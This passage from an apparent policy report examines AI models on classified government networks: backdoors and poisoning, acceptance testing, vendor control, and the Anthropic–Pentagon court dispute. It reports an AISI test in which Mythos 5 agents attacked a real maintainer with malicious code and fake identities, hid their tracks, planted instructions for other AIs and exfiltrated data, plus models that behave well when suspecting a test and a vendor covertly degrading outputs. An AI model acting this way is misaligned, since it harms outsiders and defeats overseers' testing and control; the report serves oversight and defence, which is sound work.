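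In the July test, some agents acted on text that other agents had left for them. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an agent that posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts. The agent that took the most serious actions also tried to plant hidden instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might carry them out. A hostile service could presumably use a model to write such instructions and test many versions.

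### What the defences can catch

The ratings in this table are judgements. "Trigger only" means the tests will probably find the problem only if they happen to include the trigger.

| Kind of tampering | Signed files | Records of data origin | Acceptance tests | Comparison with another vendor's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web text | No | Rarely | Trigger only | Partial, if both learned from the same text |
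| Change by a vendor's insider | Only if made after signing | No | Trigger only | Good |
| File changed in transfer | Yes | No | Trigger only, for a backdoor | Good |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | No | Partial | Trigger only | Good, if the other model had different data |
| Hostile collected text | No | Partial | Partial | Weak, because both read the same text |

Records of data origin list who supplied each document and who has handled it since. They are most useful after something goes wrong. If an agency learns that a contractor was compromised, for example, it can remove that contractor's examples and retrain its version of the model. But an accurate record does not make a document safe. The record for an intercepted email will correctly show that an adversary wrote it, and the agency will usually want to read it anyway.

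Acceptance tests are the agency's last chance to reject a fork before analysts use it. The agency should run them on the classified network, with the exact files and standing instructions that analysts will use. It should also hide the test questions from the vendor, so that nobody can train the model to pass them.

A test that finds no serious errors can still miss rare ones. If a government version of a model makes no serious errors on n randomly chosen prompts, the tester can be 95% confident that its true error rate on similar prompts is below about 3/n. For 3,000 prompts, that limit is about 0.1%. If analysts send 60,000 similar prompts a day, the model could still make up to about 60 serious errors a day.

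The calculation does not cover backdoors, because random prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word triggers. Testers can try likely ones, such as the names of foreign weapons, but not all of them. Comparing the fork with its base model may provide clues, but only to changes made after the base model was finished.

An agency can catch a backdoor while the government version is in use by having another vendor's model summarize the same reports. The agency doesn't have to guess the trigger, because a real report will eventually contain it and the two summaries will disagree. The agency would need to run a second model and have someone settle the disagreements, many of which will be harmless, so it could reserve this check for its most important reports.

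Limits on an agent's tools reduce the harm from any kind of tampering, though they do not detect it. The software around the agent can limit its access to what the analyst who started the task has, and require a person's approval before it sends or deletes anything. The software must enforce these limits because a hostile document can override limits that exist only as instructions to the model. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked detailed permission systems for agents third in importance among AI security priorities. One of the paper's contributors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, but the case for such limits is strong regardless. The limits cannot stop an agent from writing a false summary of a document it had permission to read.

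### The July 2026 test at AISI

AISI tested how well seven models could hack. In 122 runs on simulated networks, each agent had to find a protected piece of data. AISI left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the cyber classifiers, which are filters that developers use to block dangerous requests.

In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

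In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created false identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, though it said several cases came close to causing it.

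AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its task. No enemy had tampered with the model or told it to attack anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the set-up made the task look impossible within its limits, but the agent also broke those limits when it had everything it needed. Nobody had told it not to deceive people, because AISI had not thought a model with alignment training needed that instruction.

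When Anthropic replayed the task from one point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

AISI then investigated whether Mythos 5 had mistaken a real person for part of the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation and edited the agent's summary of its own work to say that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With 16 such edits, the model attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

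The model often gave bad reasons for deciding that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it noted that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which is equally consistent with a human programmer who uses one. Järviniemi and colleagues think its reasoning was biased towards whatever conclusion would let it finish the task. Such reasoning could also mislead a monitor that reads it, because the model's excuse makes the attack look acceptable.

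As AISI said, its test conditions did not reflect how companies make frontier models available to the public, but they were closer to those of some government users. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* notes that Mythos 5 goes to selected customers without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, the generally available version. The NSA's red teams used Mythos 5, and they too need a model that does not refuse to hack. Claude Gov's monitor cannot intervene. Working filters might have stopped the attack, although their absence did not cause it.

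An agent on an air-gapped network could not reach a public software project, but it might still reach a colleague's account or another office's database, and the isolation itself could fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during tests. The testers had told the models there was no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. OpenAI described another incident in which models with reduced safeguards exploited flaws in shared infrastructure and reached the internet. An agency should therefore test the barriers around an agent as if the agent might try to cross them.

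### What current tests can rule out

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios to measure how often they tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of samples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 did not try in any sample.

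The low rates are harder to interpret than the high ones. Mythos 5 mentioned that the exercise might be a test of its behaviour in only 2% of samples. Anthropic's newer models suspected this much more often, so they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, stated in 89% of samples that its tool results were fabricated, and it might attack less often if it believed the targets were real. A bad result should still count heavily against a model, because Mythos 5 had also described its real victim as simulated.

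The models' stated reasons for stopping also differed. Mythos 5's were mostly practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an email account, while Opus 5's were mostly that the attack was harmful or outside the task. An agency that recorded only whether an attack succeeded would miss this difference, and might approve a model that would attack once the obstacles were gone.

Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for watching it work. In the recreated incident, six of the seven models tested often went ahead with the attack in circumstances where, when asked separately, they answered that it would harm real people. A fork could pass an acceptance test of ethics questions and then behave unsafely on a long task. A better test would give it the tools and difficult assignments it will have in service, including some it cannot complete without breaking the rules.

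Current tests can therefore show that a fork handles ordinary work well and does not misbehave often or openly in the situations tried. They cannot rule out a backdoor with an unknown trigger, or bad behaviour that appears only when the model does not suspect a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed cases of four frontier models sabotaging safety research, but this and similar reassuring results have the same limits.

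Outside auditors could examine the vendor as well as its model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for such audits. The first matches current best practice, and only the fourth could rule out serious deception by the company. They judge that the third and fourth are not yet feasible. They recommend that governments write audits into their purchasing rules, with especially strong requirements for defence.

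Audits of commercial AI systems can go out of date within days or weeks because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. The weights on an agency's network stay the same until someone replaces them, so the agency's test results should remain valid for longer, provided that it repeats the tests whenever it gives the fork a new tool or connects it to a new set of files.

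## How vendors deliver, update and withdraw models on classified networks

The model weights on an agency's network stay the same partly because the vendor usually cannot access them. Other organisations control the running model, and which ones depends on how the vendor delivered it.

### Who can see and change a running model

Up to four parties share the work of providing a model on a classified network. The developer trains the model. A cloud provider such as Amazon owns the servers in the classified region and employs cleared staff to run them. An integrator, such as Palantir for Claude, builds the software that analysts use, including the search tools and the standing instructions sent to the model with each question. The agency owns the data and approves the system.

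An analyst using Maven might ask Claude to summarise the night's reports and get a summary that confuses two missile brigades. If the agency lets them read the logs, Palantir's engineers can check whether the search tool fetched the wrong reports or an instruction was badly worded. They can fix either fault themselves. Amazon's staff can check whether the servers are working without reading the analyst's question. Anthropic sees none of this, according to the findings of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

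If the fault is in the weights, only Anthropic can properly repair it, but Anthropic has the least information about it. Someone with a clearance would have to write an unclassified question that produces the same mistake and send it to the company, which could then train its next model on similar examples. The court record mentions feedback and requests from the department, so something like this probably happens. The process is slow, however, and some faults may appear only with classified text that nobody can send to the company.

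### Delivery arrangements compared

Anthropic delivered Claude Gov through partner platforms, with the partners and the department between the company and the analysts. This suited a young company with no classified data centres of its own, but it left Anthropic with little control over the model after delivery.

OpenAI tried to keep more control. When it announced its classified agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026, it said it would supply models only through the cloud and not on devices in the field. It said it would run its own safeguards, including classifiers it could update, and keep cleared engineers and safety researchers involved. But a classified cloud is cut off from the internet, so OpenAI's staff would have to be inside the secure network to see what the classifiers flagged. Each update would also have to pass the network's checks on incoming files.

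Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press obtained and the California court later described. Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his remark is poor evidence of how well the safeguards work. Their effectiveness depends heavily on details that are not public, such as whether a classifier can block a request or only record it. But if OpenAI can change its safeguards while the model is in service, it has more continuing influence over a classified system than Anthropic had with Claude Gov.

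Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own isolated cloud. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put GPT-4 on a network for Top Secret work, cut off from the internet, where the model could read files but not learn from them. Because Microsoft operates the service, OpenAI need not have any staff on site. Bloomberg's report came a month before Anthropic said it was first on classified networks, although Microsoft's service still needed accreditation at the time.

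Google sells an isolated version of its cloud that a customer can install in its own building and run without ever connecting to Google. Gemini has been available on it since 2025. An agency that uses it has physical control of the hardware, so Google has to trust the agency's guards to keep the model's valuable weights from being stolen.

In 2025, OpenAI physically delivered a model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and runs the model on its own supercomputer, Venado. Moving the weights is easy, because even a trillion-weight model fits on a few ordinary drives. Running the model is harder, because it requires suitable chips, software and people who can maintain both, and few intelligence agencies have a supercomputer available for this.

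The table compares these arrangements with Mythos 5, which Anthropic hosts for selected customers. Several entries are inferences from how such systems normally work.

| Arrangement | Who runs the hardware | Developer's access after delivery | Who can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov through partners | Cloud provider or contractor | None | Operator or agency |
| OpenAI's 2026 agreement | Cloud provider | Its own safeguards and cleared staff | Operator or agency, and perhaps OpenAI for some requests |
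| Microsoft's isolated cloud | Microsoft | Probably none for OpenAI | Microsoft or agency |
| Google's isolated cloud | Agency, contractor or Google | Depends on the operator | Operator or agency |
| Los Alamos | The laboratory | Only what the laboratory allows | The laboratory |
| Mythos 5 as a hosted service | Anthropic or a cloud partner | Full | Anthropic or its cloud partner |

### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

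In a memorandum of 2 March 2026, Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The memorandum is the Pentagon's main written case against the company.

Anthropic answered in sworn declarations, and again in a 96-page filing to the appeals court in April. The filing was partly a reply to questions from the judges, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). The company denied that it could see, alter or shut down a model after delivery.

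The government never produced a technical reply. The California court found that the Pentagon's record did not explain, even in outline, how Anthropic might access a deployed model. By August the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could do so, and the judge treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

"Undisputed" means that the other side did not contest the point, and no independent engineer appears to have inspected the system for the court. It is still good evidence, because the Pentagon and its contractors run the networks, so they were best placed to find a hidden connection and had strong reason to look for one. The networks' physical isolation is another reason to believe Anthropic. The platform's administrators can still switch Claude Gov off, so an agency worried about a kill switch should closely examine its cloud provider and integrator, which have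 staff inside the networks.

A vendor without remote access could still have planted behaviour in a model before delivery, and the appeals court judges were more interested in this kind of influence. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas told the lawyers to forget the real-time kill switch and asked about the model's unpredictability, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Sharon Swingle, for the government, mainly stressed trust and the prospect of "new red lines".

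The D.C. Circuit's September ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), followed that line. Katsas relied on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explain that the government had dropped its claim about manipulation after deployment, but the court thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design, as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

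The two courts' accounts of the technology are more consistent than their verdicts. Anthropic has no control over the copy of a model that an agency is already using, but it has a great deal of control over the next version the agency will want. The phrase "push updates" is misleading for an air-gapped network, though, because the Pentagon decides whether to install each new version and can keep the old one.

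The option to reject a new version becomes less useful over time, because an agency that rejects two or three in a row ends up with an outdated model. Testers cannot find everything a vendor might have changed. Even without sabotage, the vendor can decline to supply another version. The appeals court was right that a vendor keeps some influence, but so does every company that supplies a closed model.

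### What isolation costs

A vendor can detect misuse of a model on its commercial service and close the account the same day, but on a classified network it learns of misuse only if somebody inside reports it. OpenAI's cleared staff might help the company detect misuse there. With Claude Gov, the agency and its contractors must detect misuse themselves, and they may not recognise a pattern that the vendor has already seen among millions of other customers.

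Repairs are also slow on classified networks. In June 2026 the government learned of a way around the safeguards on Fable 5, a public model. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*, these safeguards are classifiers that intercept dangerous requests and send them to a less capable model. A vendor can improve such a classifier centrally for all customers at once. If the same weakness appeared in a copy on a secret network, someone would have to bring the new classifier onto that network and get it approved. If the weakness were in the weights, the agency would have to wait for the next model.

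The software that runs the model also needs repairs. It is easier to patch than the weights because engineers can replace a small part of it, but somebody still has to bring the patch across the air gap and test it. Even routine software can be disruptive. In November, the NSA had a three-day outage during urgent repairs to its classified network.

Meanwhile, the model becomes outdated. Its training data doesn't cover later events, so a version trained before a coup will keep naming the old president unless a retrieved document corrects it. Its general ability also stays the same while commercial models improve. Suppose an agency approves a model four months after its commercial release and replaces it after a year of use. The model is four months old on its first day of service, sixteen on its last, and ten on average. Replacing it every six months would lower the average age by three months,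 while cutting the test period by two months would lower it by two.

Isolation still benefits the agency. The vendor never sees the agency's questions, the model's behaviour does not change suddenly after testers have approved it, and a dispute with the vendor cannot immediately stop work.

### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Civilian agencies complied quickly, according to the California court's order. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day. The Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week, and the Department of Homeland Security was told to block them at its firewalls. An agency that reached Claude mainly through a website or a shared government portal could withdraw it simply by blocking access.

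On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. Vincent reported that in September the move was about 90% done and Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. The department did not announce that the removal was complete until 5 October, 34 days after the deadline.

Installing a different model was probably the quickest part of replacing Claude at the Pentagon. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* cites a source close to Palantir who said that swapping models was simple. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said Claude sat on top of existing software in particular parts of the network. Each of those connections had to be handled separately, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified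 system. Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon can take many months.

Analysts also had to adjust to the new model. Someone who has used Claude for a year knows which kinds of answer to check, and may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. Kahn worried that this could briefly make people more likely to overtrust the new model. The most experienced users had the most to relearn because they had developed the most elaborate workarounds for Claude's tendencies.

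The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after the order, which made Claude harder to remove. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military used Claude in those operations, as reported by MyJoyOnline. The department also needed Anthropic to cooperate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's directive required the company to keep providing its services during the transition, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

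Even apart from the BBC's reports of late use, the removal may not be complete. Contractors sell the government some products that contain Claude and others that they built with its help. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's order also barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work. It is feasible to find a Claude model inside a contractor's product, but close to impossible to find every piece of code that Claude wrote, and removing that code would serve little purpose.

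This case only weakly supports the fear that a vendor will suddenly withdraw its model. Anthropic did not withdraw Claude, and the Pentagon kept using it for about seven months after deciding to stop. The department had trouble because it had built one model into so much of its work without a tested substitute.

### How the NSA lost Mythos 5

Parts of the NSA lost access to a model much faster. The export-control order of 12 June barred only foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the company shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to TechSpot, and could not check the nationality of so many users.

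The order came after researchers at Amazon found the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon was in contact with the government before the controls came in. Anthropic thought the weakness was too narrow to justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use.

The NSA's loss of access was surprising because its cleared staff are American citizens, whom the order did not cover. Its red teams most likely reached the model through Anthropic's hosted service and lost access along with everyone else. Defense One attributed the loss to the White House's limits in its 24 June headline, but its sister site Nextgov linked the same story to the supply chain dispute, so the export order may not be the whole explanation. Only parts of the agency lost access, which suggests that others had a different route to the model or had never used it.

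*US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 1 July that both models were about to return after 18 days of export controls. An interruption of that length matters more to a team trying to find software flaws before a foreign intelligence service does than to an office that uses a model to write summaries.

The kill switch that the Pentagon feared in Claude Gov did exist for Mythos 5, and a government order led Anthropic to use it. A copy on the NSA's own servers would have kept working, but it might have taken months to approve, whereas the hosted service had apparently given the agency's teams a new model within days of its release. It makes sense to use the hosted service for work that can stop for a few weeks, and to keep an approved copy of an older model for everything else.

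### Vetted users on an unclassified cloud

A newer arrangement might reduce the risk of another total shutdown. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to American public-sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, a part of Amazon's cloud for sensitive but unclassified government work. An organisation's account owner or administrator applies through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and approved teams can use the model for cyber defence. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are available for the same purpose.

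Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) adds that approved customers can use Mythos there on data covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which restrict foreigners' access to technical information about weapons. American citizens operate the infrastructure, so if the government again barred foreign nationals from a model, a vendor could more easily keep a service like this running while it closed the rest. Anthropic does not make that argument, and keeping the service open would still depend on how well each customer controlled its own staff's access.

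Vetting also gives the vendor some control over who uses a powerful hacking tool, but it loses that control when it hands over the weights. Booz Allen, a government contractor, said that one analyst using the earlier Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in twelve days, a job that would otherwise have taken a larger team several months. The claim comes from a partner quoted in a product announcement and may be overstated, but even half the gain would be reason to check who the users are. On a classified network, the agency would have to do the vetting alone.

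### Using several vendors

Michael wants several models on the network at once to avoid depending on a single one, and the May 2026 agreements with eight companies make that possible. Military users have already found that the models suit different jobs. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both.

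A second contract is of limited use if nobody has tested the second model on real work. An agency would do better to send it perhaps a tenth of the questions every day, so that the connections work and analysts know its faults before they need it. This requires paying for extra chips and evaluations, and it puts another company's weights where an insider could steal them. The backup also fails if both models depend on the same cloud provider or integrator. I think the expense and the added risk are justified for work that matters.

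An agency that uses several vendors would still have no backup if every leading company refused a particular use, or if the government restricted all their models at once. The June order covered only Anthropic's models, but the Los Angeles Times noted that it threatened to set a precedent for the other developers.

### Weights in escrow

In software escrow, a neutral third party holds a copy of a product and releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or breaks its promises. An agency could ask for a model's weights to be held this way. Escrow makes most sense for a hosted model such as Mythos 5, because the agency has no copy. The NSA's red teams might have kept working through the June shutdown if a release of the weights had been approved and servers had been ready to run the model.

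Escrow adds less when a model is already on the agency's network, because the agency has the weights. After a break with the vendor, it would lack the right to keep using them, the tools to retrain the model and the people who know how. A useful escrow agreement would cover the training code and fine-tuning examples as well as the weights, and would state in advance what the agency may do with them. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* argues that the Pentagon needs AI systems it can modify and upgrade, but has a conflicted strategy for acquiring the intellectual property rights.

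Vendors have good reasons to resist escrow. The escrow agent's copy would be another target for thieves, and it would need security as strong as a frontier laboratory's while bringing in no revenue. The vendor would also have to deposit each new release, or the agency would eventually retrieve an outdated model. Escrow would not have helped the Pentagon with Claude either, since the department had the model and wanted to remove it.

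### Open-weight models as another source of supply

An agency that downloads an open model can keep it for as long as it likes. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open models therefore give a state the most control over its own AI, because a government that holds the weights does not depend on a vendor's policies, finances or cleared staff.

Grogan is right about the danger of hosted models, as the NSA found in June. But an agency can possess a model's weights without an open licence. The Pentagon possessed Claude Gov's closed weights, and Anthropic could not take them away. An open licence adds permission to retrain the model and to hire any contractor to maintain it.

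Raschka found a three-month gap between open and frontier models, so the paper's claim that open models have reached frontier performance is too strong. The best open model is also Chinese, which should concern an American intelligence agency, though not a thief, because the model could contain a backdoor. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was nearly six months behind.

A six-month handicap matters less if the agency can replace an open model more often. Let g be the number of months by which a model trails the best closed one at its release, d the months from release to approval, and T the months between replacements. Averaged over its time in service, the model is behind the frontier by

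g + d + T/2

For the closed model in the earlier example, g is 0, d is 4 and T is 12, so the average is 10 months. An American open model on the same schedule would be almost 16 months behind. If the agency could approve open models in two months and replace them every four, the average would fall to just under 10, slightly better than the closed model. (The figure for g is a little pessimistic, because Raschka's gap includes the time since Ergo came out.)

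An agency probably could not work that fast. It would need its own engineers to fine-tune each release and its own testers to do what the vendor's safety teams do for a closed model. Few people with these skills work for the government, and private companies pay them far more. A company that gives models away can also stop at any time, which would leave the agency with the last model it downloaded, and that model would become outdated.

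Open models are therefore most useful as a backup. An agency could keep a tested open model on each important network, fine-tune it on the same examples as its version of the vendor's closed model, and run it on a sample of the daily work. The backup would usually perform somewhat worse than the main model, but analysts would still have a model they knew how to use if the vendor left or the government ordered it out.

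## Who may limit and inspect the use of a government fork

A vendor cannot monitor or switch off a fork on an air-gapped network, so any limit on its use has to come from the model's training, from software that the agency or its contractors run, or from people with the clearance to inspect how it is used.

### Which limits survive an air gap

Suppose an officer has location data bought from advertising companies and asks a fork to list every American who attended a certain protest.

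The fork might refuse a request because of its training. Trained refusal is the only vendor-set limit that works on a closed network without anyone's help, but it is imprecise. The fork cannot check whether a court approved the request, and an officer can split the job into harmless-looking pieces. An agency that holds the weights could also retrain the fork not to refuse, though with a closed model this would probably break its contract.

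A filter could block the request only if the system's operator keeps the filter on. A contract could forbid the request, but the vendor would not learn of the breach. The contract still has some force, because agency lawyers read it, a reluctant officer can point to it, and a vendor that does find out can withhold the next version. The law applies on every network, but it can be enforced only if somebody discovers the violation.

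| Limit | Does it work on an air-gapped network? | Who can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes, though the model may misjudge a request | The vendor in its next version, or anyone able to retrain the weights |
| Filters | Only if the operator runs and updates them | The operator or the agency |
| Contract | Only if someone inside respects or reports it | The vendor and the agency, by agreement |
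| Law | Yes, if someone discovers the violation | Congress, or the executive for its own policies |
| Internal oversight | Yes, if inspectors can read logs and test the model | Agency leaders and the president |

### How the Anthropic dispute began

The Pentagon first used Claude Gov under a policy that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and attacks targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

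Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception. He described this as a demand for a role in approving operations, while the court treated it as an offer to relax the limits. Even if this was a concession, a commander could reasonably object to having to call a company during a crisis.

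On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. That month, an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software supplier about Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), media reports that Anthropic put in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The California record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job or doubted that it should do it. Dario Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

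Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated Claude as a danger and the second treated it as essential.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. Hegseth signed the formal designations under two laws on 3 March, and Anthropic received them on 4 March.

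That same day Michael emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal. In the email, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, Michael asked for one change to a clause on bulk data collection. The Pentagon wanted "in accordance with" the law where Anthropic had written "only as permitted under" it. Anthropic's wording could have required officials to name a law allowing what they did, while the Pentagon's might have required only that they broke none. The difference could matter a great deal for purchased data, which American law covers poorly. Seventeen minutes after the email, the press published Amodei's angry internal memo about OpenAI's deal, and the two sides never signed.

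### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures before her. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

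Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. She was interpreting Section 3252, a 2010 law that covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. She held that Congress had aimed the law at covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

Lin also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in his announcement, and the Pentagon cited the company's hostility "through the press" in its risk memorandum. The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. But it had also told the court that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of the contract, and Lin took this to mean that accepting the terms would not have protected the company.

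The procedure was poor too. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his six identical letters to committees discussed none. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from doing other business with Anthropic.

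Lin accepted some of Anthropic's arguments but rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The designation that the D.C. Circuit reviewed was based on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product so as to disrupt or manipulate how it works. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

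Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates what Claude does by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. On this reading, the supplier's motive is irrelevant. He thought the words "any person" and "manipulate" do not suggest hostility, unlike "adversary" and "subvert" in the older law. In passages quoted by RedState, Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", and that the manipulation was a "certainty" rather than a risk. He accepted that Lin could reasonably have found no bad motive.

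The majority also accepted that no milder measure would do. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could have ended the contract without labeling the company a threat. According to National Law Review, the court replied that giving the same security reasons in an ordinary termination would have been just as damaging, and that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude. The court also doubted that Anthropic had been damaged, because its reported valuation had passed $900 billion. But a high valuation does not rule out lost business, and Lin's order had been protecting the company from the broadest measures since March.

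On free speech, the majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term. The department had tolerated the company's advocacy for years and kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI. On procedure, the majority held that notice soon after the decision was enough, because the 2018 law lets an agency delay notice in urgent cases.

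Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that "otherwise manipulate" covers only subversive or deceptive acts because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She wrote that the law does not reach "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor whose lawful limits it disliked. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

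### Is an open limit a form of manipulation?

The best argument for the majority is that Congress chose broader words in 2018 than it had used in the 2010 law. If it had wanted to cover only hostile acts, it could have copied "adversary" and "subvert" from the earlier law.

But Congress may have made the change for a narrower reason. "Any person" also covers a bribed employee at a friendly supplier, who might not count as an adversary. And if every unwelcome function is manipulation, "maliciously" adds nothing to the law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own account of the threats supported a different reading. National Law Review adds that a company that can cut off non-paying customers or send software updates could now be a supply chain risk. Henderson's reading of the statute is more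 convincing.

The majority had a better point about how these models behave. Nobody can state exactly which requests a trained model will refuse, even if a contract states a limit precisely. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Knowing that the vendor was honest about its principles does little for an officer whose request fails during an operation. But every vendor's model is unpredictable in this way, and the California court found that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract.

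By the time of the hearing, the government worried mainly that Anthropic might secretly build limits into a future version and that testers would miss them. This worry gained some support in June, when Anthropic's technical documentation for its new commercial models revealed that the models would detect requests about developing frontier AI and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible, according to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

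The episode involved commercial models and a policy Anthropic had disclosed, and it came three months after the designation, too late to justify it. But it showed that a vendor may deliberately make a model less useful without telling the person using it. An agency could require vendors to disclose every limit they knowingly train into a fork. That would be much milder than exclusion, but it would depend on the vendor's honesty.

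The courts' disagreement about free speech is harder to resolve because Trump and Hegseth complained about Anthropic's terms and its public statements together. No company is known to have refused the same terms without commenting publicly, so there is no direct comparison. Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and a boycott, which look more like punishment than the Pentagon's decision about its own suppliers does.

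### The request for a rehearing

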